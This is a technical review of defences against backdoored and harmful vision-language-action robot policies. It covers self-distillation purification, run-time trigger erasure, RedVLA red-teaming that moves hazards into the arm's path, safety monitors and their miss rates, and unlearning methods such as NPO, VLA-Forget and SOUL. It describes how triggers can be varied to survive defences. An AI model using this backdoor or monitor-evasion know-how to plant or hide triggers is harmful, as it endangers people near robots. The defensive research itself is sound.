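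The purification method in *TMT* gets the correct actions from the backdoored policy itself. The policy still acts normally when it can't see the trigger, so a frozen copy can serve as the teacher for a second copy, the student. The procedure, called self-distillation, has four steps:

1. Set up two simulated scenes that are identical except that one contains the trigger.
2. Let the teacher choose actions from its view of the clean scene only.
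3. Carry out those actions in both scenes, so that the arm and the objects stay in matching positions.
4. Train the student to give the teacher's action from either view.

If o is the clean view, õ the view with the trigger and u the instruction, the student's weights ψ minimise

L(ψ) = E [ ‖π_ψ(o, u) − π(o, u)‖² + ‖π_ψ(õ, u) − π(o, u)‖² ]

where π is the teacher, π_ψ is the student, and E is the average over the recorded pairs. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second teaches the student to act as if the trigger weren't there. (For DropVLA, the triggered input also has the word "carefully" added to the instruction.)

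Suppose the teacher moves the hand 0.4 units to the right in the clean scene, while the trigger makes the student move it 0.6 units to the left. The first term of the loss is 0 because the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and the second is (−0.6 − 0.4)² = 1. At first, therefore, only the error on the triggered view changes the student. If the student later moves the hand 0.41 units to the right without the trigger and 0.38 with it, the loss falls to 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005.

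An older defence for classifiers, Neural Attention Distillation, also has a teacher and a student. As *Selective Amnesia* explains, the teacher is a copy of the model after clean fine-tuning, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. But if that fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place, as it often does in VLAs, the teacher can pass it on to the student. A developer who knows the trigger can avoid this problem by keeping the trigger out of the teacher's inputs.

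*TMT* tested the method on LIBERO-10 with three backdoors, letting the student control every evaluation rollout.

| Backdoor | Success without trigger, before → after | Success with trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0.0% → 95.5% |

Clean success changed by −2.2, −0.4 and +0.4 percentage points. Even the largest change may be due to chance. With 500 rollouts per condition, two equally good policies would differ by at least 2.2 points about one time in six.

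The method worked on all three backdoors, but *TMT* calls the evaluation preliminary. The evaluation covered one suite in simulation and did not test a changed trigger or a second backdoor.

An attacker can use a different version of the trigger from the one the developer found. *BadVLA* reports that its trigger patch still worked when moved to the centre or another corner of the image, and to some extent when it covered only 1 percent of the picture. A student model trained on a large patch in one corner might learn to ignore only that patch. The developer should vary the trigger's size, position, colour and lighting during purification and keep some versions back for testing.

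A second backdoor would probably survive. If its trigger appears in neither scene, the loss contains no example of the harmful behaviour and only trains the student to copy the teacher. If its trigger happens to appear in both scenes, the student learns to copy the harmful action too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment on language models with eight backdoors each, in which researchers remove one at a time to see whether the others weaken. No comparable experiment on robots appears to exist.

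The paired scenes are also harder to create outside a simulator. Two real tables soon stop matching, because a cup may slip from the gripper at one but not at the other. A developer could instead record clean rollouts and edit a picture of the trigger into the images, but this may not reproduce the shadows and changing angles of a real object.

### Erasing the trigger from the camera image

Developers can also leave the weights alone and remove the trigger from what the policy sees. Bera, the system that Li and colleagues developed, does this while the robot runs, without knowing the trigger in advance. It first uses about a fifth of the available successful runs to learn what image tokens normally look like inside the policy. For each new token b, it then computes

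s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

where μ is the average normal token and Σ describes how normal tokens vary. A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction where tokens normally vary little. Bera marks tokens with a high s as suspicious, but keeps only those that also attract unusual attention in the policy's deeper layers. It hides the corresponding parts of the image, and a separate network fills them in from the surroundings. The policy then acts on the repaired picture.

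Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with four tasks, such as grasping a can and shaking hands. The trigger was a checkerboard that covered 10 percent of the view, and the attacker's goals included making the robot hit a teddy bear or the table. Each task had 30 trials. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

| Policy | Attack success, before → after | Clean success, before → after |
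|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.3% → 5.0% | 82.5% → 80.0% |
| DexGraspVLA | 93.3% → 8.3% | 87.5% → 85.8% |

The robot sometimes failed its task even when the attack was stopped. With Bera, DexGraspVLA completed its task in 89 of 120 triggered trials, or 74.2 percent. DeDe, the best of the six other defences, reached 34.2 percent. When the researchers blanked out the suspicious tokens without filling in the hidden areas, the average of clean success and the share of attacks prevented fell from 87.5 to 68.3 percent.

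Bera did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. Fu and colleagues' TrustVLA, which repairs images in a similar way, is meant to stop safely when a trigger affects the whole image or can't be separated from the objects in the task. They don't promise recovery in those cases. Neither system would help with a trigger that isn't in the image. In *State Backdoor*, the trigger was the arm's starting position, so attack success was still 86 percent after the researchers compressed the camera images to half their original quality.

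Painting over a real object can also create a new danger. If the trigger is a box on the table, the repaired image shows an empty surface, but the arm can still hit the box. The backdoor also remains in the weights, so it becomes active again whenever the filter misses the trigger or somebody copies the policy to a robot without the filter.

The output of a run-time filter might still be used to repair the model permanently. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the defender hides suspicious parts of the training images, records the model's answers and fine-tunes the model on them. Multimodal diffusion language models kept about 90 percent of their ordinary performance with 45 percent of the image tokens hidden, so most of the answers were still usable. For a robot, the repaired image could serve as the clean scene in self-distillation,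 so the defender would not need two matching scenes. This is untested, and any trigger the filter missed would put a harmful action into the training data.

### A trigger found a week before release

Suppose a team is testing an arm for a warehouse and discovers, seven days before release, that a yellow cup makes it drop whatever it is holding. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Stop the release and any existing use of the policy. Save the weights, the training data and the rollouts that revealed the trigger.
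2. Find the source. Search the demonstrations for yellow cups, and test whether the base model also reacts to one. If the base model can't do the task well enough to test, treat it as suspect.
3. Look for a trusted checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model that predates the suspect data or comes from an independent source the team can verify. Good test results alone don't make a checkpoint trustworthy, since the backdoored policy had those too.
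4. If there is one, clean the demonstrations and fine-tune again from that checkpoint.
5. If there isn't, purify the policy by self-distillation with many versions of the cup, or consider unlearning from examples of the harmful behaviour.
6. Test the result with versions of the cup that the training didn't include, repeat the ordinary tests, and check that the removal lasts.

The team may not be sure whether the trigger is the cup, its colour or a word in the instruction. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) suggests unlearning each candidate in turn and keeping the version of the model in which the attack stops working. When the recovered trigger is spread across the whole image instead of forming a compact pattern, the paper falls back on clean fine-tuning. Given the results on VLAs, a robotics team should be wary of that fallback.

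The argument for retraining is that the model may contain backdoors nobody has found. An attacker who planted one trigger could have planted several, and self-distillation removes only those the team knows about. Retraining from a trusted checkpoint removes them all, provided the new training data are clean. The team then has to rely on the origin of the model and data, which it can investigate, instead of a list of triggers that may be incomplete.

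Li and colleagues object that retraining models with billions of weights costs too much and may make them generalise less well. This is a strong argument against training a VLA from scratch, but a weaker one against repeating a fine-tuning run the team has already paid for once. Purification may not save much time, because it is also a training run and needs paired scenes. The main obstacle to repeating the fine-tuning is more likely to be the lack of a trusted checkpoint.

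If the new policy isn't ready within the week, the team should postpone the release, at least for robots that work near people. Meanwhile, the team could use a purified policy behind a safety barrier, with a run-time detector on and yellow cups kept out of the area. Failures there would do less harm, and the team could watch for signs of a second trigger while it trains the replacement.

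## Unlearning a harmful behaviour from examples of it

Self-distillation works because the developer can remove the trigger from the scene and train the policy to copy its own behaviour without the trigger. If a robot learned a dangerous behaviour from ordinary demonstrations, there is no trigger to remove, but the developer can still collect examples of the behaviour and adjust the weights until the robot stops showing it. The main test of this approach on VLAs looks encouraging, but the results don't include how often the policy misbehaved before the unlearning, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

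### Finding harmful rollouts

A policy with a harmful behaviour may still pass every ordinary test. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such failures deliberately, which is known as red-teaming. It provokes harmful rollouts without changing the instruction or tampering with the model. The software records where the arm travels, grasps and moves back and forth in normal rollouts, then places one hazardous object, such as a knife, in one of these places.

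If nothing dangerous happens, the software moves the object and runs the policy again:

p ← p + α (x\* − p) / ‖x\* − p‖

where p is the object's position and α is the step length, normally 1 centimetre. To provoke a collision, x\* is the point where the arm came closest to the object. To provoke a dangerous grasp, it is the nearest point where the gripper closed. If a knife lies 3 centimetres from that point and the arm keeps to its path, three steps bring the knife into the gripper.

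After at most ten such rounds on LIBERO, the intended unsafe behaviour occurred in 64.9 percent of rollouts with OpenVLA and 95.5 percent with π0.5. More capable policies behaved unsafely more often, because the skill that lets an arm reach reliably for a bowl also lets it reach reliably for a knife lying on the bowl. OpenVLA-OFT, which is much better than OpenVLA at ordinary tasks, behaved unsafely in 90.5 percent of the staged rollouts.

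The researchers repeated the test on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. The arms had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and without hazards they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. With a knife on top of the target object or cups in the arm's path, the arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 percent of trials, with ten trials per task.

Developers can't simply put these rollouts into a forget set. In one simulated example, a robot arm was told to put a bowl on the stove, but it picked up the knife lying on the bowl's rim and carried that instead. The movement was roughly right for the bowl, so a policy that unlearned it might also fail at the ordinary task. The developer first has to decide exactly what was wrong, in this case grasping a knife when the instruction named a bowl. Testers also have to define each hazard in advance, so the search won't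 find kinds of harm that nobody thought of.

The same rollouts can train a monitor instead. *RedVLA* describes one that reads π0's internal features and stops the arm when they look dangerous. On tasks it was trained on, the monitor reduced the share of unsafe rollouts from 90.9 to 31.4 percent, and ordinary success fell by 4 percentage points. On new tasks, it reduced the share from 98.3 to 46.7 percent, and ordinary success fell by 10 points. Since so many unsafe rollouts got past the monitor, it makes sense to try changing the policy as well.

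### Three sets for a knife handover

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot for the bread knife and it offers the knife blade first. The demonstrators may never have done this. They may only have passed spoons and pens far end first, and the policy now passes knives the same way.

To unlearn the habit, the developer sorts examples into three sets.

| Set | Examples for the knife handover | Intended result |
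|---|---|---|
| Forget | The robot turns the blade towards a person's hand | It stops doing this |
| Retain | It picks up cups, opens drawers and puts bread on a plate | It does these as well as before |
| Boundary | It offers the knife handle first, passes a spoon far end first, or slides the knife into a block blade first | These similar but legitimate actions survive |

The boundary set matters because easy ways to stop the habit can also remove useful behaviour. The robot could refuse to touch knives, stop handing things to people, or drop whatever it is holding when it sees a hand. Each would give a perfect result on the forget set, and a retain set full of cups and drawers might not reveal the damage.

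The developer also has to choose which steps of a harmful rollout to put in the forget set. If a rollout has 100 steps and the blade turns towards the person only in the last 20, the first 80 show the robot reaching for the knife and gripping it, just as it would in a safe handover. Including all 100 steps would train the policy against those movements too.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning in language models as making the model behave as if it had been trained only on the retain set. This definition doesn't fit the knife handover, because the forget examples come from tests of the finished policy and were never in the training data. The developer could try to trace the habit to particular demonstrations, as CUPID does for failures. But if the cause is a collection of harmless spoon handovers, deleting them would remove a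 useful skill. The developer therefore has to judge unlearning by the robot's behaviour rather than by which data it has forgotten.

### When the same movement is both right and wrong

Pushing a knife forward blade first is correct when a robot is facing a knife block but dangerous when a hand is in the way. In *Beyond alignment*, an article in *Science Robotics*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need layered safety guardrails that take such context into account. Pappas, the senior author, gives a similar example in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), where hot water can be poured into a mug or onto someone's hand. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whoever is asking, but no list of forbidden movements would make a robot safe, because the same movement can be harmless or harmful depending on the situation.

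The same movement can belong in the forget set or the boundary set, depending on context. The policy can learn to tell the two cases apart only if its inputs differ between them. If the robot's only camera is on its wrist and a knife hides a person's fingers, the two cases may look almost identical, and no training method can teach the policy to treat them differently. A second camera might then help more than a better unlearning method.

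Robey and colleagues recommend three kinds of protection: explicit rules for the AI system, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes safety information. Their co-author Barez goes further in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) and argues for protection that works even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that the arm cannot enter. A fixed zone would also prevent every legitimate handover, so the rule for the knife would have to depend on what the robot is holding and which way the knife points. Unlearning can make violations rarer, but it can't replace such a barrier.

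### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Ordinary training makes the recorded action more likely. The simplest way to unlearn it is to run the same procedure in reverse, which is called gradient ascent. For a forget set of inputs x and unwanted actions y, it minimises

E [ log π(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the unwanted action. The lower the probability, the better the result, and there is no point at which the training has done enough.

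Gradient ascent damages a model because it changes the model most forcefully when the unwanted action has almost disappeared. It pushes an action token's score down with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. For example, the push is only 0.1 when p starts at 0.9, but reaches 0.99 once p has fallen to 0.01. The changes spread to weights that other behaviours need. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, language models soon produced gibberish.

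Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

(2/β) E [ log( 1 + ( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )^β ) ]

where π₀ is the original model and β sets how quickly the training eases off. This multiplies the push from gradient ascent by

w = 2π^β / ( π^β + π₀^β )

With β = 1 and an original probability of 0.9, w starts at 1, so the push is again 0.1. At a probability of 0.5, the push is about 0.36, and at 0.01 it is only 0.02. The method almost stops pushing on an example once the model has largely unlearned it. In a simplified setting, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from the original at a constant rate, while under NPO that distance grows only logarithmically.

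They also tested both methods on Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, using biographies of 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 10 percent of the authors, only NPO combined with a loss on the retain set made it forget meaningfully while keeping it useful. The retain loss also improved the forgetting, up to a point. The researchers suspect that it preserved the form of the answers, so the model wrote fluent sentences with the wrong facts.

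Both methods make the recorded action less likely without specifying what the robot should do instead. That is acceptable when a model unlearns a biography, because a fluent wrong answer is a good result, but a robot holding a knife could replace one dangerous action with another. OpenVLA's action bins are so narrow that a policy could give the recorded bin almost zero probability, switch to the next one and still point the blade at the hand. It could also switch to a distant bin and swing the knife somewhere worse.

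Developers can avoid this by giving the model a replacement behaviour. Language-model researchers sometimes train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. Similarly, a robot holding a knife could be trained to stop or, better, to turn the handle towards the person. If developers can record such handovers, they can use ordinary fine-tuning on them instead of unlearning.

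### Choosing which weights to change

Gradient ascent and NPO can alter every weight in the model. A more cautious approach is to look for the weights that matter most to the unwanted behaviour and change only those. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) do this without further training in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*.

Their method, SSD, measures how important each weight i is by averaging the squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight. It does this once for the whole training set, giving Fᵢ, and once for the forget set, giving Fᵢᶠ. If Fᵢᶠ is more than α times Fᵢ, the software multiplies the weight by

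min( λ Fᵢ / Fᵢᶠ, 1 )

where α controls how many weights the method selects and λ how strongly it shrinks them. Suppose α is 10, λ is 1, and a weight has an importance of 50 for the forget set and 2 for the training set as a whole. Since 50 is more than 10 times 2, the method multiplies the weight by 0.04, which almost removes it. If the overall importance were 40, the weight would stay as it was.

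SSD needs the training data only once, to calculate each weight's overall importance, but a developer who has downloaded someone else's policy may not have that data. The method also relies on the unwanted behaviour using weights that other behaviours largely don't use. Foster and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, which had to forget a class such as rockets. Turning a wrist towards a person uses much the same skills as any other handover, so there may be few weights that SSD can safely shrink.

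*SalUn* (2023) also uses gradients to find the important weights, but it then trains only those weights instead of shrinking them. This lets the model adjust, although the result still depends on choosing the right weights.

### How VLA-Forget works

Ranjan and Polyzou adapted these ideas to robots in *VLA-Forget* (April 2026). They argue that a harmful behaviour can be spread over all three parts of a policy like OpenVLA: the visual encoder, the projector and the language backbone. If the developer edits only the encoder, the robot may no longer recognise the object that triggered the harmful movement but still tend to make that movement. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (October 2026) also treats the correction of recurring errors as unlearning.

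The method starts by collecting the three sets. For every forget example, it looks for similar scenes or instructions in which the robot's behaviour was acceptable, and these become the boundary set. It then scores the layers to decide where to make changes. For a layer in the encoder or projector with weights θ, the score is

φ = ( ‖g_f‖ / ‖θ‖ ) · ( 1 − cos(g_f, g_r) )^α

where g_f and g_r are the gradients of the losses on the forget and retain sets, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Layers score highly if they strongly affect the unwanted behaviour and can change without harming the rest.

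For example, suppose two layers both have weights of size 10, and α is 1. The first has a forget gradient of size 2, but its two gradients point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, so it scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The second has a forget gradient of size 1 and a cosine of −0.2, so it scores 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. The method ranks the second layer higher despite its smaller forget gradient, because changing it should do less damage.

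In the language backbone, the score is the size of the forget gradient divided by the size of the retain gradient. The published settings select two layers in the encoder, two in the projector and three or four in the backbone. Training changes only LoRA adapters on the selected layers, and the developer can remove these adapters if the robot gets worse.

The training uses four losses. CE is the cross-entropy, the penalty for giving the recorded action a low probability, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

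| Loss | Formula | Examples used | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | CE + β KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Retain set | Down |
| Forget | CE | Forget set | Up |
| Mismatch | KL(π ‖ π₀) | Forget set | Up |
| Features | Squared change in the outputs of the encoder and projector | Retain and boundary sets | Down |

The combined objective is to minimise

L_retain + λ_feat L_feat − λ_f L_forget − λ_m L_mismatch

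The mismatch loss pushes the policy away from all its original predictions on the forget set, which should make it harder for the policy to return to them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues warned against maximising this kind of difference, because a moderate, stable difference gave better results in their tests than a large one. The mismatch loss seems to help slightly in VLA-Forget. Without it, task success fell from 78 to 75 percent and safety violations rose from 5 to 7 percent.

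The objective also shows what happens if the same view and movement appear in both the forget and retain sets. Leaving aside the other terms, their combined loss is

CE − λ_f CE = (1 − λ_f) CE

With the paper's OpenVLA setting of λ_f = 0.7, the loss is 0.3 CE, so the policy keeps learning the movement, but more weakly. With λ_f = 1.2, the loss is −0.2 CE, so the policy unlearns the movement everywhere. Neither setting makes the robot both put the knife in the block and keep it away from the hand.

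Training then goes through three stages, each limited to one part of the policy:

1. **Vision.** Changes to the encoder weaken the visual cues behind the unwanted behaviour.
2. **Projector.** Changes here break the link between those cues and the language model.
3. **Language and action.** Changes to the backbone make the unwanted action tokens less likely.

The boundary set offers no protection in the third stage. It affects only the feature loss, which compares the outputs of the encoder and projector. Those two parts no longer change by then, so the feature loss stays constant. The model could therefore lose a safe, handle-first handover in this stage unless the developer also puts it in the retain set.

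Within each stage, the losses can pull the weights in opposite directions. VLA-Forget deals with this through PCGrad, a method from training on several tasks at once. If two updates g and h conflict, meaning that g · h is negative, PCGrad replaces g with

g − ( g · h / ‖h‖² ) h

and does the same for h. Suppose the best update for the retained behaviour changes two weights by (1, 0), and the best one for forgetting changes them by (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which doesn't help the retained behaviour. PCGrad turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the new sum of (0.5, 1.5) helps with both.

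After each round, the software measures forgetting and retention, and training stops when both are high enough. If forgetting is still too low in the third stage, the software adds the backbone layer with the next highest score and continues training. Without this stopping rule, violations fell only from 5 to 4 percent, while task success dropped from 78 to 66 percent.

### Results on OpenVLA

Ranjan and Polyzou compared five methods on OpenVLA with data from Open X-Embodiment. They count a safety violation when the policy still performs a forbidden action, such as moving towards the wrong object, in response to prompts chosen to provoke it. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the policy lost when predicting action tokens on retained examples.

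| Method | Task success | Safety violations | Accuracy lost on retained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 68% | 17% | 28 points |
| SalUn | 71% | 12% | 26 points |
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 5% | 45 points |
| NPO | 74% | 8% | 23 points |
| VLA-Forget | 78% | 5% | 21 points |

Gradient ascent removed the unwanted behaviour as well as VLA-Forget did but ruined much of the policy. Compared with NPO, VLA-Forget's task success was only 4 points higher and its violations only 3 points lower, while results typically varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs. VLA-Forget also beat NPO on a block-pushing dataset called PushT and with a different policy, π0-FAST, which makes the advantage more credible.

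The comparison with gradient ascent is somewhat unfair, because that baseline apparently had no retain loss to protect the rest of the policy. When Ranjan and Polyzou removed the retain-preservation term from VLA-Forget, its success rate fell to 64 percent. A comparison with gradient ascent plus a retain loss would have better shown what the layer selection and the three stages add.

They also applied VLA-Forget to each part of the policy separately.

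| Parts changed | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 65% | 12% |
| Projector | 75% | 15% |
| Language | 74% | 8% |
| Vision and projector | 72% | 10% |
| Vision and language | 70% | 6% |
| Projector and language | 77% | 6% |
| All three | 78% | 5% |

Editing a single part clearly worked less well, and the language backbone mattered most. Adding the vision stage to the other two improved each result by one point, which could easily be chance, so the figures don't show that all three parts are necessary. Ranjan and Polyzou say they included the vision stage mainly to make the policy less dependent on visual triggers. A developer short of time could probably leave it out, at least when the harmful behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a particular object.

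The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, had a larger effect. At the lowest learning rate, VLA-Forget reached 80 percent success with 11 percent violations, and at the highest it reached 62 percent success with 3 percent violations. A developer can therefore choose how much competence to give up for fewer violations, but no setting eliminated them. A violation rate of 5 percent would mean that the kitchen robot pointed the blade at someone in one of every twenty situations that provoke the habit. The violation rate also rose after the model was compressed.

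### No starting point and no clear rollouts

None of the main tables includes the unedited policy, so they don't show how much the unlearning changed its behaviour. A violation rate of 5 percent would be a great improvement if the original rate was 60 percent, but almost none if it was 7 percent. Likewise, the task success rate of 78 percent could be close to the original or far below it. Accuracy on retained examples fell by 21 points, which suggests some damage, though task success need not have fallen by the same amount.

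Another problem is that Ranjan and Polyzou describe the success rates on Open X-Embodiment as closed-loop results, meaning that the policy's own actions determine what it sees next, but the dataset consists of recordings. If the policy moves the hand left where the demonstrator moved it right, the next recorded image still shows the hand on the right. Researchers can check whether the policy predicts the recorded action, but they can't tell from a recording whether it would have recovered and finished the task. Testing that requires a robot or a simulator that reproduces the scene, and the paper names neither for this dataset.

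The figures may therefore come from a comparison with recorded actions, or from a simulator that the paper doesn't mention. If they come from recordings, they could miss the failures that matter most, in which small errors accumulate. A switch to a neighbouring bin could also count as successful forgetting, even though the robot would move almost exactly as before.

The behaviours in the experiments were also milder than those in the paper's illustrations, which show a robot that stops moving towards a person's hand. The forget targets listed for the experiments are a group of prompts in PushT and a blue object. Unlearning how to handle a blue object is a reasonable first test, but it doesn't involve the difficulty of the knife handover, where the robot must still be able to use the same object safely with nearly the same movement.

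A more convincing test would run the policy in LIBERO or on a real arm before and after unlearning, in harmful, ordinary and boundary scenes. It would also compare the result with a policy fine-tuned on corrected demonstrations. If fine-tuning worked as well, developers would have little reason to use a method with four losses and three stages.

### Forgetting trajectories in reinforcement learning

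In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards instead of copying a demonstrator. Its training data are trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards. Developers sometimes need to remove the influence of particular trajectories. *TrajDeleter* (2024), a method for agents that learn entirely from recorded trajectories, trains the agent to do worse in states from the unwanted trajectories while keeping its performance elsewhere. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) makes an agent forget a whole training environment.

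These methods suit an owner who wants their data removed from a model, but they are less suitable for removing a dangerous habit, because making an agent perform worse does not necessarily make it safer. An agent that has become clumsy whenever a person reaches for a knife has forgotten the trajectory but may be more dangerous than before. To use these methods on a VLA trained by imitation, the developer would also have to define rewards.

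### Retraining under safety constraints

A developer who is willing to define rewards can go further and train the policy to do its task safely. SafeVLA, a 2025 method that *RedVLA* describes as safe reinforcement learning, takes this route. It belongs to a family of methods that choose the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected safety cost stays within a limit:

maximise E [ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E [ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

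Here R is the reward for progress on the task, the cost c is positive whenever the robot does something dangerous, and b is the most that c may add up to. For the knife, c could be 1 whenever the blade points at a hand less than half a metre away. A common way to enforce the limit is to multiply c by a weight and subtract the result from R, increasing the weight as long as the total cost exceeds b.

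Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, this method encourages the robot to find another way to hand over the knife, such as turning the handle towards the person, because the robot earns its reward only if the person gets the knife. The training can also cover situations missing from the forget set, because the simulator calculates the cost in any situation the robot reaches.

However, the developer needs a simulator with realistic people and objects, and a rule for every kind of harm. The training usually takes a large number of rollouts, whereas VLA-Forget was limited to 60 updates on OpenVLA. The limit b also applies to the average across rollouts, so if b is 0.05 and each violation lasts a single step, a policy can point the knife at someone once in every twenty rollouts and still be within the limit. A backdoor would probably survive the training because its trigger is unlikely to appear in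 the simulator.

Nobody appears to have compared SafeVLA with VLA-Forget on the same harmful behaviour. For the knife handover, a team with a good simulator would do better to start with constrained training, because it rewards the safe alternative directly. Unlearning makes more sense when the team has examples of a narrow habit but no way to simulate it, and the robot could safely respond by stopping.

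## Unlearning through the policy's internal features

VLA-Forget makes unwanted actions less likely without identifying what inside the policy leads to them. SOUL, a method published in October 2026, searches for internal signals that accompany an unwanted behaviour and trains the policy to suppress them. With SOUL, a common grasping error became much rarer and the robot succeeded more often. But the error still occurred in about a third of simulated rollouts, and nobody appears to have tried SOUL on a dangerous habit or a backdoor.

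### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each layer of a policy turns every token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in OpenVLA's language backbone. The policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so it spreads each quantity over many numbers that also hold parts of other quantities. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, a developer can't look up one number to see whether the policy treats the gripper as empty.

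A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list x for one token and calculates an activation αᵢ for each of several thousand features. Most activations are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from them, as Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ

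Here b is a constant list, and uᵢ is the direction of feature i, a list as long as x that stays the same for every input. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, with λ setting how strongly.

Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6), b is zero, and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly from the first two directions, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with an activation of 2. The activations add up to 2.8 with two features and 2 with one, so training favours the single feature. If the policy often produces a list like x when the gripper has closed on nothing, the SAE tends to learn a direction for that state.

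SOUL enforces sparsity more directly. Its SAE has 4,096 features, keeps the 100 largest positive activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

The SAE learns without labels, so researchers work out afterwards what each feature means. Ahmed and colleagues named a feature "gripper closing next", for example, only if the gripper was about to close at least 90 percent of the times the feature was active in new episodes. They then held named features at a high value while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 kinds of motion on OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved as the feature's name described from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent.

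On π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. A feature can therefore be reliably active during a behaviour without causing it in the way the feature's name suggests. This is a risk for any method that picks features by when they are active.

Features can also be too specific to be useful. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that most features in the VLAs they studied matched memorised sequences from particular demonstrations. Suppressing such a feature would probably help only in scenes like the memorised one. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this finding partly to averaging all the tokens of a camera frame before training the SAE. They found many general features by treating each token separately, as SOUL does.

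### Acting on a grasp that never happened

In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues use SOUL against state hallucination, in which a robot acts as if it had achieved something that it hasn't. They distinguish three forms:

- **Grasp:** the gripper closes in empty space without touching the object.
- **Transport:** after a failed grasp, the closed gripper moves towards the destination without the object.
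- **Place:** the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

A grasp that touches the object but slips doesn't count as a hallucination.

The term describes what the arm does, which may have different causes. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or started closing too soon. Ahmed and colleagues try to distinguish these causes by checking whether the feature for closing is active while the one for being near the bowl is not. But their automatic diagnoses matched the simulator's record of what went wrong in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

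### Scoring the features

SOUL chooses which features to change in five steps:

1. Run the policy and sort the rollouts into clean successes, failures with a hallucination, and ordinary failures. (Rollouts that succeed despite a hallucination fall into none of these groups.)
2. Divide each image into regions, such as the gripper, the target object and the background, and average each feature's activation over the tokens in a region.
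3. Take the highest value during the rollout, because a grasp lasts only a moment.
4. Average these peaks over all rollouts with the same outcome. This gives H for hallucination failures, C for clean successes and N for ordinary failures.
5. Score every pair of feature and region.

Lee and colleagues use regions because, in hallucinating rollouts, the policy paid less attention to the gripper and the target object and more to the background. In simulation, the software provides the region outlines, but people had to draw them for real camera images.

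The score for suppressing a feature adds two differences and subtracts a third:

[ H − ½(C + N) ] + [ H − N ] − [ C − ½(H + N) ]

The first bracket is large if the feature is most active in hallucination failures. The second is a check that the feature doesn't simply respond to any failure, and the third penalizes features linked to success. The expression simplifies to 2.5H − 1.5C − N.

Take an invented feature in the gripper region. At one moment of a failed rollout, the gripper covers four tokens with activations of 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.9. If that is the peak, and other hallucination failures have similar peaks, H is 0.9. Let C be 0.2 and N be 0.4. The brackets are then 0.6, 0.5 and −0.45, and the score is

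0.6 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.55

If the feature were just as active in ordinary failures, with N at 0.9, the score would drop to 1.05.

The formula doesn't adjust for how active a feature usually is. A feature with H at 10 and both C and N at 8 would score 5, although it distinguishes the outcomes less clearly than the one in the example. Dividing each feature's activations by their typical size would be an easy variation to test.

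SOUL suppresses the five highest-scoring pairs and strengthens the five with the highest C − ½(H + N), the pairs most closely linked to clean success.

### Training the adapters

The policy's original weights and the SAE both stay frozen, and training changes only LoRA adapters. If z is a feature's average activation in its region, the two losses are

L_forget = E [ (1/5) Σ z² ] over hallucination failures

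L_retain = −E [ (1/5) Σ z ] over clean successes

and training minimises L_forget + λ L_retain, where λ now sets the weight of the retain loss.

The slope of z² is 2z, so the push against an unwanted feature is nine times as strong at an activation of 0.9 as at 0.1. The push weakens as the feature fades, much like NPO's and unlike gradient ascent's. The retain loss, by contrast, pushes equally hard however active the success features already are.

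Like gradient ascent and NPO, the two losses don't specify a replacement action. This matters more for the robot that offers knives blade first than for a policy that often grasps correctly, because the robot may not have learned a safe way to hand them over.

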